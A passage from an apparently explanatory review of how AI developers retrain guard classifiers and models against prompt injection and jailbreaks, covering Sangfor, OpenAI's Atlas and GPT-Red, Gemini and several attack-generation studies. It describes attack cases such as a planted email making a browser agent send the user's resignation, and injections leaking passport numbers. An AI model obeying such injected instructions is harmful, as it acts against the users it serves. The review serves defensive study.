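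The labels on harmless messages also need to be very accurate. If Cisco wants a detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of messages, but people have mislabelled 1% of the harmless test messages as attacks, the test cannot show whether the detector meets the target.

Swanda and colleagues write that use by businesses has validated the system, but they report no attack success rates, false refusal rates or measured response times. Their account usefully describes how to organise the work, but provides little evidence of how much protection the system gives.

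### Six updates to one guard classifier

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such numbers for a guard classifier sold by Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company where two of the authors work. Since April 2026, an automated system has done most of the work of updating the classifier.

Sangfor's staff take about two hours to confirm a new threat and prepare at least 30 examples. Language models then take about five hours to write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. Checking and selecting the examples takes three hours, and training takes six. The whole process takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the classifier needs extra training. Staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours per threat.

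These hours begin when staff confirm the threat, not when attackers first use it. Sangfor hears about many threats from customers, its own testers and published research. Its software also looks for groups of unusual conversations, but alerts staff only when a group contains at least 30, so it could miss an attack used only a few times.

Before release, a new version must have an F1 score of at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier one. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the classifier misses harmful messages or flags harmless ones. The system trains every version from the same starting model on the examples selected for all threats so far, which helps each one keep what earlier versions learned.

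Ming and colleagues published every version's scores on six of the threats. Readers can use these scores to see how much an update helped against threats the classifier had not yet trained on.

| Threat, in order of update | Original classifier | Just before its own update | Just after its own update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
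| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

For the last five threats, updates for earlier threats raised the score by an average of about 7 points, and the update for the threat itself then added about 36. Earlier fixes therefore helped a little with new threats, but the classifier still needed to train on each one. Three of the six threats are new subjects rather than new kinds of prompt attack, so it isn't surprising that one fix did little for the next.

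The fixes also worked against other attacks of the same kind. The final classifier scored between 92 and 97 on three sets of jailbreaks that Ming and colleagues reproduced from other research and did not use for training.

An update can also reduce false refusals. The original classifier flagged 67% of harmless role-play messages, and the updated one flagged fewer than 2%. The paired examples probably helped by teaching the classifier that role-play can be either harmful or harmless.

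In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over. Ming and colleagues kept the human confirmation step because it makes the cycle harder to poison. Their tests used fixed sets of messages, so they don't show how long an updated classifier would withstand someone trying to get around it.

### How OpenAI hardened Atlas

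ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an update the company made after discovering a new class of attacks. OpenAI found them with its own attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its attempts by being rewarded when they succeed.

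OpenAI's attacker sends a proposed attack to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the attack several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI doesn't show outsiders the agent's full reasoning, so its attacker has information that real attackers lack.

In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

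OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacker, concentrating on attacks that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. OpenAI also uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions given to the model and the other safeguards around the model.

OpenAI published its method, the demonstration and the finding that its attacker had discovered strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. It did not publish the attack success rate before or after the update, the number of attacks it found, the time it took to fix them or any change in false refusals. The account shows that OpenAI can complete the cycle, but not how much safer this update made users.

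OpenAI doesn't expect to eliminate prompt injection. It compares the problem to scams and expects attackers to keep adapting. It aims to find attacks before outsiders do and to make it harder for attacks to succeed. Fortune quotes OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, as naming "rapid response loops" among the company's main investments.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reported more figures, this time for a stronger attacker of the same kind. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a class of direct attacks that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. The attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI also found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests. This is much better evidence than the company gave for Atlas, but if the success rate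 is close to 10%, an attacker who can try repeatedly may still get through.

### Old and renewed attacks on Gemini

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how retraining affected Google's model. They used automated attackers to produce thousands of successful attacks on simulated conversations, paired each with a response that ignored it and completed the user's task, and trained Gemini 2.5 on these pairs.

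They first tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate was 92% against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. They then used three automated methods to develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table shows how often the best attack from each method made the model send out a user's passport number.

| Method and tool | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
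| TAP, email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP, calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic, email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor Critic, calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search, email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam Search, calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

The training had included the email tool but not the calendar, yet the average attack success rate fell by about 47 percentage points for both, so the protection carried over to an unfamiliar tool. But the protection depended heavily on the attack method. Beam Search, which tends to produce unnatural text, almost stopped working, while TAP, which writes ordinary language, remained nearly as successful as before with the calendar.

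Shi and colleagues note that they would have overestimated the new model's security if they had tested it only against the old attacks. The two models differ in more than this training, so the table doesn't isolate the training's effect. Gemini 2.5 is more capable, and Shi and colleagues suggest that this may have made it easier to manipulate with ordinary language.

Adding another layer considerably reduced TAP's success rate with the calendar, to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. This layer was a warning, placed after the untrusted text, that told the model not to reveal private information. The warning is hard to use in a real product because users sometimes want an assistant to share their details, for example when it books a flight.

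Shi and colleagues found that the training caused no noticeable loss of general ability. They conclude that such training is necessary but not sufficient, partly because nobody can list every possible attack. They used the same three methods to create the training attacks and to test the result, so an attacker with a different method might do better.

### Whether training on known attacks generalizes

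Critics of this approach argue that a model trained on known attacks learns to resist those attacks and little else. The Gemini results partly support this claim, as does the failure of the trained defences among the twelve that Nasr and colleagues broke. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) accept that models quickly overfit to the patterns in a limited collection of attacks.

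The OpenAI researchers reply that the collection doesn't have to stay fixed. They trained GPT-Red and a varied group of defending models at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward when a valid attack succeeds. A defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

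There is some evidence that this works, since almost none of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against Sol, even in test environments that OpenAI had kept out of training. But Sol had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, which made the test favourable. The result shows that Sol learned to resist that attacker in new situations, and is weaker evidence that it would resist an attacker who thinks differently. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

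Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea in *DARWIN*, with less favourable results. They attacked models from two earlier projects, LSA and MAGIC, which had also trained an attacker and a defender against each other. The new attacker succeeded more than 92% of the time against every model those projects had released. Qi and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the result shows that renewing the attacks during training doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker that wasn't part of that training.

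A training loop can also produce many nearly identical attacks. *PIPETTE* (2026) questions whether a stronger automated attacker leads to a better-defended model. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers compared two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained one copy of the small model Qwen3-4B on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

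| Tool used for training | Practice tasks broken | Successful attacks collected | Worst result after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% |

The tool that found more attacks produced the weaker defence. The last column represents 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40, so chance could explain some of the difference, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks that worked. Both tools had checks meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, so changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text could satisfy them.

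PIPETTE instead sorts attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers who could revise their attacks about 250 times succeeded on at most 10% of the same 40 tasks on the three models tested this way. With no attack present, the retrained Qwen3-4B completed 63 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, up from 60 before retraining.

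Renewed attacks therefore seem better than a fixed list if the attacker keeps finding different techniques. To test this, a developer can leave one technique out of the training and see whether the updated defence resists it. This is a better test than counting successful attacks, which doesn't show whether the techniques differ.

### Whether updates keep pace with attackers

New attacks appear quickly. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Even with Sangfor's fastest cycle, repairs would have taken several of those days if Sangfor had handled the attacks one after another.

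Companies don't always act on the attacks they hear about. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), researchers reported a flaw in the chatbot Grok in June, and it was still leaking users' data when journalists wrote about it in August. A faster way to retrain a classifier would not help in such a case unless the company decided to use it.

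Peng and colleagues recommend bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, to help companies learn of attacks before criminals exploit them. Outsiders can also find problems that a company's automated attacker isn't looking for. OpenAI describes how CAISI, a US government testing body, combined ordinary software flaws with an attack on ChatGPT's agent. CAISI had at first thought the product's other protections made the software flaws useless to an attacker, but the combination succeeded about half the time. An automated attacker trained only to write malicious text would probably have missed this combination, and retraining the model would not have repaired the software.

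Attackers can also automate their search for new attacks. In a reconstruction of the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, GPT-Red found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private, but Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, which lacks GPT-Red's special training. It roughly matched the humans with a single attack and did better when it could test its attacks on the target first.

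The attacker that Qi and colleagues built goes further by collecting new techniques from public sources, discarding those that don't work and learning from its failures. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-5.5. Anyone with a similar system could start looking for a way around an update the day it comes out, so developers need to run their own attacker against each new version before releasing it.
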